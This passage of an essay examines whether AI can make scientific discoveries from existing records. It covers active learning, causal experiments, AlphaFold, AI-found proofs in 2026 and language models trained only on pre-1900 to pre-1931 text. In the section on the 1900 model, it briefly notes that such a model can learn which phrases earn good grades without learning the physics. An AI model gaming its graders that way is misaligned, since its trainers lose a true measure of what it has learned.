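In a test by Dasgupta, choosing its own data helped a learner only once its error was already close to the minimum. The task was to separate two overlapping groups of points, each point described by ten numbers, and the best possible rule had an error of 5%. The learner that chose its data did no better than a passive one until both had reduced their error to about 8%. It then improved faster, and after 50 labels it had reached an error that the passive learner would need about 500 labels to reach.

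A learner that chooses its data badly can do worse than one that doesn't choose at all. In another of Dasgupta's examples, 90% of the data lie in two large groups at the ends of a line, with two small groups in between. The learner draws a boundary after a few random labels, then keeps requesting labels for the points nearest to it. It never checks one of the small groups, which it wrongly treats as all negative. However many labels it gets, its error stays at 5%, although 2.5% was possible. A passive learner would eventually have sampled that group by chance. An active learner can avoid the problem by keeping every explanation that still fits, instead of only the current best one, and requesting labels where those explanations disagree.

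### Questions that save computation

In the examples so far, choosing saves data. It can also save computation, even when the data already contain the answer.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, each symbol determines which state it moves to next, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. In Angluin (1987), *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, the learner tries to identify an automaton whose states it can't see. It may ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string. It may also propose a complete design and ask whether it is right. If the design is wrong, the learner receives a string that only one of the proposed and actual machines accepts.

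To find out whether two strings lead to the same state, the learner adds the same endings to both and compares the answers. If any ending gives different answers, the states are different. Each wrong design leads the learner to at least one state it had missed, so it proposes at most 99 wrong designs for a machine with 100 states. The total work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the machine.

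Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* proved that learning finite automata from random examples is as hard as breaking standard encryption systems, including RSA. In these systems anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the owner of a secret key can decode it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt as many messages as they like and collect examples of coded messages paired with the originals. Kearns and Valiant showed that automata of moderate size can do the decoding, given suitably prepared inputs, so a fast way to learn automata from random examples would break the encryption, even if the learner did only slightly better than guessing.

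The difficulty is finding an automaton that fits the examples, not getting enough examples. There are about 2^1,429 ways to build a 100-state automaton that reads zeros and ones. By a standard counting argument, about 10,000 random examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any 100-state automaton that fits them all will classify at least 90% of new strings correctly. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, with unlimited computing power, would search through all the possible automata. A real system can't, and more random examples wouldn't help it much, because the eavesdropper already has as many as it has time to read.

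This result applies to the hardest cases, and many automata are easy to learn from examples. It also rests on the unproven assumption that the codes are secure. Angluin and Kharitonov show in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under similar assumptions, several richer kinds of machine and formula remain hard to learn even when the learner can ask about any example. Similarly, some encryption systems are designed to stay secure against an attacker who can have any message decoded except the one they want to read.

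The AI with the complete library could therefore be unable to work out a fact that the published data fully determine, even though a few well-chosen tests would have revealed it easily. Nobody knows how often scientific problems are like this. Unlike a code, a cell isn't designed to be hard to decipher, but it may be hard to decipher anyway.

### Coverage and the combination lock

The largest gaps between choosing and not choosing appear when success requires many correct decisions in a row. Imagine a lock with 20 steps and two buttons. At each step one button moves the lock forward and the other sends it back to the start. The number of records a learner needs depends on how somebody collected them:

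| How the data were collected | Records needed to learn the combination |
|---|---|
| Random tries from the start | About a million |
| Tries chosen one at a time, with progress visible | At most 21 |
| Tries chosen one at a time, with nothing visible until the lock opens | About 500,000 on average |
| Each button pressed once at each of the 20 positions | 40 |
| A recording of somebody opening the lock | 1 |

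A random try succeeds once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million. The records still reveal something, since half of the tries get past the first step and a quarter get past the second. But each further step takes twice as many records as the one before. (With only two buttons, half a million might be enough, because a try that fails at the last step also shows which button was right.)

A learner that chooses can repeat the steps it already knows and experiment only with the next one. Each mistake reveals the correct button, so it makes at most 20 mistakes before it opens the lock. If it can't see its progress, it can only avoid repeating failed combinations, which halves the average number of tries. Choice therefore helps a lot only when the learner gets feedback along the way. Medical researchers have a similar reason to look for early signs that a treatment is working, since a trial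 that shows only who has dementia ten years later gives little guidance about which step went wrong.

The last two rows of the table show that a learner doesn't have to choose anything if the data cover the right situations. If someone could set the lock to any position and pressed each button once at each position, a passive learner could work out the combination from the resulting 40 records. It could also do so from one recording of an expert.

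Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. They studied offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from a fixed set of recorded actions and results. The people collecting the data must fix their rule for acting before they know how the system works. If there are S situations, A possible actions in each, and H decisions in a row, the number of recorded runs needed to get within ε of the best possible score is at least on the order of

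A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

With two actions, 20 decisions and at least 21 situations, the first part is again 2^20. This is a worst case, but it holds even for acting at random, which is the best rule anyone could fix in advance. If there are few situations or few decisions, the number stays manageable. Xiao and colleagues note that passive and active collection work about equally well when one decision doesn't affect the next, as when a doctor picks one of ten drugs and sees the result.

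Xiao and colleagues prove that improving on a nearly optimal rule can also take exponentially many records. Suppose a hospital's standard treatment is nearly as good as possible, and the only better one requires 20 unusual decisions in a row. The hospital's records may contain thousands of successes but no case that follows the better treatment past the first few decisions.

Much of the other theory they review avoids this result by assuming good coverage. If every relevant situation and action turns up in at least a fraction m of the records, the number of records needed grows only in proportion to 1/m. Some results require only that the data cover what the best decision-maker would do, as the expert's recording does for the lock. These results are consistent with the theorem because they assume coverage that random tries fail to provide. Xiao and colleagues also observe that the promising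 experiments in offline reinforcement learning nearly always used data from a noisy version of an almost optimal decision-maker. A system can do well on such data and still fail on records from people who didn't know what to do.

Coverage isn't always enough, though. Real problems have too many situations to visit one by one, so a learner has to generalise from those it has seen. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2021 proof by Andrea Zanette about learners that generalise by adding up weighted features of each situation. If such a learner has to decide in advance what to sample, it may need a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of features, even if it can choose any mixture of situations and actions. A learner that can decide what to sample as it goes needs far fewer.

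### Measurements on causal systems

Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results can also reduce the number needed to find causes, though not in the worst case that Eberhardt and colleagues considered. Suppose a scientist knows from observation that 1,023 genes form a chain, and that influence spreads in both directions from one source gene, but doesn't know which gene is the source. Changing the middle gene affects only the genes further from the source, so it shows which side the source is on. By repeatedly changing the middle gene of the section that could still contain the source, the scientist can find it in at most nine experiments. A scientist who must choose every experiment in advance needs 511, because changing neither of two neighbouring genes would leave it unclear which of them might be the source.

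The same principle applies to more complicated systems. According to *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026), a learner can be guaranteed to eliminate wrong causal models quickly only if an intervention can split the surviving models into two groups of similar size. If every available experiment tests just one model, the learner has to check them one at a time, as in the search for the narrow band of acidity.

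Hammar and Stadler (2025), in *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning*, compared a passive and an active learner on a real computer system that ran two web services. The task was to predict how response times depend on the number of requests, the processors assigned to each part of the system, and the routing of traffic. The passive learner only monitored the system, which ran in one fixed configuration. The active learner changed the settings, choosing changes that were expected to reduce its uncertainty without disrupting the services too much. After 30 measurements, the passive learner's error score had fallen from about 2.8 million to 2.77 million, and the active learner's to 84,000.

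This comparison mixes two advantages, because the active learner both intervened and chose its interventions. The passive learner would have done badly however long it watched, because nobody ever changed the number of processors. Hammar and Stadler also gave both learners the causal diagram, so the learners only had to learn the strength and shape of each effect. To get the correct answers for scoring, the researchers had worked through the possible settings for several days and collected more than 30,000 measurements of each variable. A fixed plan with good coverage also revealed how the system behaves, but it took roughly a thousand times as many measurements.

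Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, isolated the effect of choice better by letting every learner intervene. On a simulated 30-variable system, their method reached an error of 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random interventions and 5.79 for intervening on each variable in turn. On a five-variable system, it intervened almost only on the causes of a variable with more than one cause, where the relationship was hardest to learn. However, before each choice, the method tried four candidate interventions on the simulated system and kept the best. A laboratory would have to run all four, so the threefold improvement overstates the benefit of choice alone.

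The learner in *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) starts with no data and has to find both the causal diagram and the strength of each effect. It looks for the rival model hardest to tell apart from its current best one, then favours experiments that separate the two. This did better than random interventions with the same number of measurements. Xu and Zhang also prove that, for the straight-line relationships they study, a learner loses nothing by testing only the highest and lowest setting of each variable. A learner that knows what kind of system it is studying can therefore make some good choices without feedback.

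A learner gains little from choosing its own data if it chooses badly. In Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, two language models that picked their own interventions did worse than a simple statistical method.

### Whether more data can replace choice

If the deciding case makes up a fraction p of the records, a passive learner needs about 1/p records to see it once. For the antibiotic, p is about one in a thousand, so choosing the tests is helpful but not necessary. A laboratory with a cheap enough robot could test at random and get the same answer. For the lock, p is one in a million. Most laboratories can't collect a million records, but a database of 100 million patients would be large enough. For the robot arm reaching for a cup, p is one in 10^20, so no realistic amount of random data would be enough. For the web services, p was zero, so even unlimited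 monitoring would never have recorded the deciding case.

Choosing data makes the clearest difference when the cases that would settle a question are extremely rare otherwise and the learner can tell that it is getting closer. It also matters when the existing data are sufficient but nobody could do the computation needed to learn from them, as with the hardest automata. In that case a larger archive doesn't help, though a faster computer or a better method might.

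The scientific record is much better than random data because scientists chose most of their experiments based on earlier ones, but they chose them to pursue their own questions. For example, 1,000 drugs can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Published trials and hospital records cover many of the common pairs but very few of the groups of three, and they are unlikely to include a combination that nobody had a reason to prescribe.

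The AI with the complete library has only those records. An oracle that can request tests could learn the lock's combination in 21 tries if someone else pressed the buttons and reported how far each try got.

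## What can be discovered from published results, proof and simulation

An oracle that can't request tests has only what people have already recorded and whatever it can work out from that. How much it can discover this way depends on the field. In mathematics, this was enough in 2026 to solve problems that the best mathematicians had worked on without success for more than a century.

### Causal claims in text

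By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations can't settle what every intervention would do unless some causal assumptions are available. A language model only observes the text it learns from, but that text can contain causal assumptions. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as a "loophole" through which a model could learn about causes.

They give the example that countries where people eat more chocolate also win more Nobel prizes per person, with a strong correlation of 0.79. A table of national figures can't show whether chocolate helps people win prizes. But somebody may also have written that rich countries can afford both more chocolate and more research. For a model that learns from text, this sentence is one more observation, yet it supplies the causal information missing from the table.

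The loophole is consistent with the theorem because somebody first had to get the causal knowledge, by experiment, argument or guessing. The model inherits any mistakes they made.

A year later, many of the same researchers were more sceptical. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models merely recite causal facts from their training data. For example, a scientist can measure the temperature at many heights and infer that altitude affects temperature, while a model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They suggested that only the scientist has what we call understanding. They added that articles can be false, which would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong.

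The models Zečević and colleagues studied were much weaker than today's. In the 2022 tests, GPT-3 suggested that a woman could move a heavy stone by using a metal rod as a lever, but also answered that a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers. The distinction between reciting and understanding is also less sharp than it looks, since most scientists also learned from reading how altitude affects temperature. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right causal fact, wherever it got that fact.

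The objection matters more for questions that nobody has answered in writing. A system that could only repeat causal facts would never answer them. An oracle can discover something from the record only by combining facts that no one has combined before.

### Connecting separate findings

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease by connecting two groups of published papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to stick together. The other reported that people with Raynaud's, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

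*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the typical time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients with the primary form of the disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack on at least one later visit in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose attacks resulted from another illness did not benefit.

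This weakly supports Swanson's idea for one form of the disease. If fish oil did nothing, a difference at least as favourable as five in 11 against one in nine would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers said they ran the trial because fish oil helps blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply, so they may have had the idea independently. In 1988 Swanson used the same method to link magnesium deficiency to migraine, and later trials of magnesium have had mixed results.

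Two true findings can also together suggest a false conclusion. In the 1980s doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, and that certain drugs suppressed them. They reasonably inferred that the drugs would save lives. In a trial that reported its first results in 1989, 7.7% of patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo.

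The number of possible connections makes this worse. Ten thousand substances and 5,000 diseases form 50 million pairs. Suppose 5,000 of these pairs are real treatments, and an oracle accepts all of them but also 1% of the rest. It would propose about 500,000 false treatments along with the 5,000 real ones. A better reasoner would make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to test its proposals.

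AI systems can now make such proposals from data as well as from papers. In October 2025 researchers at Google and Yale described C2S-Scale, a language model trained on gene activity in more than 50 million cells. They used it to predict how more than 4,000 drugs would affect cells' display of fragments of their proteins, which helps the immune system find tumours. They wanted a drug that would strengthen this display only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this, an effect nobody had reported. The researchers then tested the drug on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. On its own, the drug had no effect on the display, but with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, it increased the display by about 50%.

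This was a new and correct prediction from existing data, though so far only about cells in a dish. A new experiment was needed to confirm the prediction but not to make it.

### The experiments behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of success with existing data. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a contest that uses proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. Its typical error was about the width of an atom, far smaller than that of any other entry.

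AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank and ran no experiments of its own. Researchers had been adding to this archive since 1971, mostly with structures they determined by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, repeating the work would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compared related proteins from many species. If two positions in a protein tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds.

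AlphaFold is good evidence that a passive learner can do better than any human at an important scientific task. However, laboratories had spent decades measuring exactly what it had to predict. It is less reliable for proteins that switch between several shapes, because the archive of measured structures often records only one. Nobody has a comparable archive of the causes of Alzheimer's disease.

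### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need new facts about the world, because the answer to a question usually follows from the definitions and axioms they have agreed on, even if nobody can find the proof.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that AI agents found it in 88 hours, building on earlier human research. OpenAI released hundreds of further results in October. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single agent given a single prompt.

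On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a panel of forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another problem of this rank by the end of the year.

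The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept every step.

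The proof also depends heavily on published results. It appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry, according to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives an independent check of the proof and a guide listing the published results it uses. An AI with the complete library would have had all of these results.

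Systems that find such proofs do get feedback. If a draft proof fails in Lean, the checker reports where, and the system can change that step and try again. It chooses each attempt based on earlier ones, like the learner who opened the combination lock one step at a time. But the checker's answers follow from axioms and rules the system already has, so they save computation without adding any observation of nature. An AI with a computer could get this feedback inside a closed library.

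The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that superhuman discovery doesn't always require contact with the world. They don't show how far this extends beyond mathematics. Around 1830 mathematicians published consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. They could prove theorems in each, but no proof could establish which geometry describes real space. Williams also raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

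A correct proof may not give people much understanding either. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, not answers. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, a computer had checked every step, but nobody could yet explain it. Rubinstein's guide was already 265 pages long and still left the main inequality dependent on 13 unproved statements.

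### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also do much of their work by reasoning from known laws. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from across the field. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring areas would need much longer. One problem was to redo a calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. An agent had to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and give the resulting number.

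OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3. Without internet access it solved 46, so it must have learned much of the physics literature during training. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

In the one problem that no agent solved, the agents had to work in the opposite direction, from a curve to an equation that would produce it. That is closer to discovering a law than to applying one. One failure is little evidence, though, especially since the solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

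Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-defined calculation comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, find an interesting question and turn it into something they can calculate. In the team's experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. As of October 2026, no agent working alone had made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. So agents could probably help a great deal where scientists know the laws and the calculations are hard, but there is much less evidence that agents can find new laws.

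### When a simulation can replace an experiment

Computers can also add to the record by simulating situations nobody has observed, and a simulation can be a step towards a proof. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that fluid speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. Tao describes the strategy as building an approximate solution numerically, then proving that an exact solution exists near it.

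The equation x³ = x + 1 is a much simpler example. A calculator suggests a solution near 1.3247. At x = 1.32 the left side is about 0.02 smaller than the right, and at x = 1.33 it is about 0.02 larger. Since both sides change smoothly, they must be exactly equal somewhere in between.

The theorem is about the equations, not real water, which consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. In a post that September, Tao (2026) wrote that scientists already understood well what computer models of fluids can and can't do, and that a proof either way would not radically change weather forecasting. Scientists learned where these models work by comparing them with wind-tunnel measurements and real weather.

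A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the relevant laws and the values to put into them, and have enough computing power. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons with full explosions in 1992, and its laboratories came to rely on simulations to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. They could do this partly because they had records of more than a thousand earlier tests to check the simulations against. They also kept running smaller experiments on the materials.

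Some simulations require too much computation to run, even when the laws are known. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of 50 particles with two states each requires 2^50 numbers, or about a thousand trillion. For 300 particles, it requires more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and they often need experiments to find out which ones to trust.

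In biology the problem is more often a missing measurement. Suppose that every hour a brain cell makes 100 molecules of a harmful protein and clears a fixed fraction of what it holds. The protein levels off at 10,000 molecules if that fraction is 1%, but at 1,000 if it is 10%. If nobody has measured the fraction, a faster computer can't determine which total is right.

A simulation also can't reveal a law that the programmer left out and that doesn't follow from the laws included. An oracle that simulated cold mercury with the physics of 1907 would predict the wrong resistance.

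Chaos limits simulations as it limits any other forecast, even when the laws and quantities involved are well known. A simulation of a chaotic system can still give useful averages, which is why scientists can project the climate decades ahead but cannot forecast the weather on a particular day that far in advance.

### What is missing from the record

Simulations and inferences can only be as good as the results they start from, and researchers publish their successes more often than their failures. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared published papers on 12 antidepressants with the files of the American drug regulator. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials to be positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as negative, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. A reader of the journals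 would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the regulator's figure was 51%.

An oracle with the regulator's files could have found this discrepancy, as Turner did. But most laboratories don't have to report their failures to anyone. An oracle could estimate how many results are missing from a field, but it couldn't recover them.

Failed experiments can be valuable training data. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College and Purdue University described a model trained on thousands of reactions from old laboratory notebooks. Many of the reactions had failed, and readers of the published literature could not have found those failures. When the chemists used the model to choose conditions for making new crystals, 89% of the attempts worked, compared with 78% when chemists relied on their own judgment.

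Practical skill is also missing from most papers, as it was from those on the early blood test for syphilis. The largest gap is everything nobody has tried. Chemists have registered a few hundred million substances, while a common estimate of the number of possible small, drug-like molecules is 10^60. An oracle could often make good predictions about untested molecules that resemble tested ones. But if a molecule works in a way nobody has observed, the record may contain nothing from which the oracle could predict it.

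## Tests of language models trained only on historical text

Nobody knows how many discoveries a better reasoner could make from today's scientific record. For older records, we know some of the discoveries that came next, so researchers can train an AI only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery too.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis set 1911 as the training-data cutoff for his test of whether an AI could find general relativity, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports. Einstein completed the theory four years after that date.

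In May 2026 five researchers published more formal rules for what they call the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and compiles everything people knew before it. The experts also describe the unsolved problem without hinting at which facts later turned out to matter. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

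The system may also ask for experiments, and a team of experts supplies the result of any that scientists of the period had done or could have done. If an experiment was impossible with the period's equipment, the system may design another approach, and the team has to carry it out.

Hassabis's version is closer to the AI with the complete library, while the Einstein Test examines an oracle that can request data. Being able to request data could make a large difference. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in packets, 11 years before Robert Millikan published precise measurements of the photoelectric effect that supported the idea. A system that requested and received those measurements would have an easier problem than Einstein had.

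### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test with a model called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's notes on one version, the model was next trained on physics texts and on answering questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay.

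*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes what happened when Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it usually failed, and it more often imitated the language of old physics books than showed any grasp of how the phenomena were related.

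Even the good answer falls far short of Einstein's theory, which gives the energy of each packet. Suppose it takes 2.3 units of energy to free an electron from a metal. A packet of blue light with 2.8 units can free one, with 0.5 units left over. A packet of red light has only 1.8 units, so red light frees no electrons however bright it is. "Separate pulses" implies none of this. Readers today can also pick out the promising answer easily because they know Einstein's theory. A physicist in 1900 who read all the model's answers would have had little reason to prefer that one.

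The prompts gave the model a lot of help. If physicists in 1900 had a thousand puzzling observations, a prompt that points to the one that matters provides about ten bits of information. Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity. Training can supply hints too, because anyone who grades the answers today already knows the modern theory. A model can learn which phrases get good grades without learning the physics.

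*GPT-1905* describes another model that Hla trained on text from before 1905. The text had about 40 billion tokens and included Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but nothing on special relativity, so the model's starting point was closer to Einstein's.

### Keeping later knowledge out

If the training data includes even a little text from after the cutoff date, a model may repeat a discovery instead of making it. According to the notes on one of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla trained another version on cleaner data.

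A larger model had the same problem. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can enter the training data because some modern documents carry the wrong date and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. AI transcription tools make fewer errors than older software on scanned pages, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

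Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. In the later stage of training, when a model learns to answer questions, every word in the example answers had to come from a passage written before 1913, apart from common words such as "the". By contrast, Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website, after this training.

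Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring how much descriptions of historical events surprised a model. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2^−120, its surprise is 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues had used a similar measure to study how well talkie could anticipate the future, and found that its surprise was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoffs of the historical models they tested, but not for a modern model.

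These averages show that most later knowledge is missing, but they can't rule out the presence of a particular idea. An encyclopaedia article on relativity might take up 5,000 tokens, or one part in 52 million of talkie's training text. Before anyone credits a model with a discovery, somebody needs to search its training text for it.

(Talkie couldn't take Hassabis's test anyway, since physicists had published both theories of relativity long before 1931. Its developers suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.)

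### Weak models and poor copies

Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Someone who guessed would get about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
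| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so its failure to discover relativity is not surprising. The test is a little unfair, because some questions concern things nobody knew about in 1900. Levine and colleagues built a model with the same design as talkie and trained it on modern text with the same amount of computing. They found that removing questions about later knowledge roughly halved the gap between the two models' scores.

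They attribute much of the remaining gap to the subjects that old texts cover and to the many mistakes software makes when it turns scanned pages into text. A model trained on this uncorrected text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by hand. Simple corrections raised this to about 70%.

Talkie can generalise a little beyond its sources. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that decodes the message. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, and all the correct programs were about this simple. The models improved slowly as they got larger.

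In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far behind today's leading models. A person reading 300 words a minute, eight hours a day for twenty years, would get through only about a billion words, and Einstein surely read less than that. The historical record is small for current training methods, even though Einstein needed far less text.

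### Whether relativity needed a "jump"

Better copies and larger models might not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he thinks language models are good at induction, which finds a general rule in many cases, and increasingly good at deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. Abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling, and he thinks the models can't perform the kind that produced general relativity.

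When Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, Newton's law of gravity had almost no known errors. The main exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A neural network learns by reducing its errors. Zahavy argues that a network trained on the astronomical data of the time would have had almost no error left to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it towards a new theory of space and time. A system that tried to compress the data would probably have added Vulcan instead, because curved space complicates the theory before simplifying it.

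Zahavy's history is a good argument against relying on average prediction error, because Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds per century are only about one part in 12 million of the angle it travels in that time. But a small error can be strong evidence. This one was many times larger than the measurement uncertainty, and astronomers had looked for Vulcan during eclipses without finding it. Physicists had also confirmed to about one part in a billion that all objects fall at the same rate. Newton's theory treats this as a coincidence, while Einstein's explains it. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences would have had this one to investigate. The history therefore counts against some ways of learning from data more than against learning from data in general.

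Zahavy grants that an AI could do much of the rest. It might notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's idea of time. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive his final equations, perhaps sooner than he did. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake.

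Zahavy dates the "jump" to 1907, when Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. A physicist in a closed box accelerated by a rocket through empty space would see everything fall to the floor, as it does on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

In Hassabis's test, an AI with everything written up to 1911 could read about the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907 and used in 1911 to calculate how gravity bends light. The test would then mostly cover the work that Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. To test the jump to the equivalence principle itself, the record would have to stop in 1906.

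Zahavy proposes giving AI a world model, a realistic simulation in which it could act without a laboratory, for example by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens. Einstein only imagined the falling man, and Eddington's eclipse observations came four years after general relativity was complete. So even if Zahavy is right that current models can't jump, Einstein's example suggests that reasoning can go well beyond what experiments have tested.

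Zahavy bases his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump mainly on this one historical case. AI has since made discoveries that seem to involve new concepts. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined existing ideas. This is evidence against a general inability to invent concepts, but weaker evidence against Zahavy's view that in physics the jump depends on experience of the physical world.

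### Predicting orbits without finding the law

A model can fail to find a law even when it has plenty of data. In a 2025 study that Zahavy cites, Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned to predict the planets' paths. But the researchers found that its answers implied different laws of force for different sets of planetary systems, and all of them were wrong.

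Predicting a planet's path doesn't require a law of force. If a single planet orbits a star, its future positions follow from the size, shape and direction of its ellipse and the time it takes to go round, which is how Kepler described orbits. Newton's law adds that the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, for any planet and star. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out, Newton's theory also came from observing the planets, but it applies to everything that moves slowly compared with light.

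A lack of experiments doesn't explain the model's failure, because the planets' accelerations can be calculated from their paths, and Newton inferred the law of gravitation from much less data. The study shows that a system trained to predict what comes next may learn something narrower than the general law. Mullainathan suggests also judging models by how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain.

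### Giving the test to modern models

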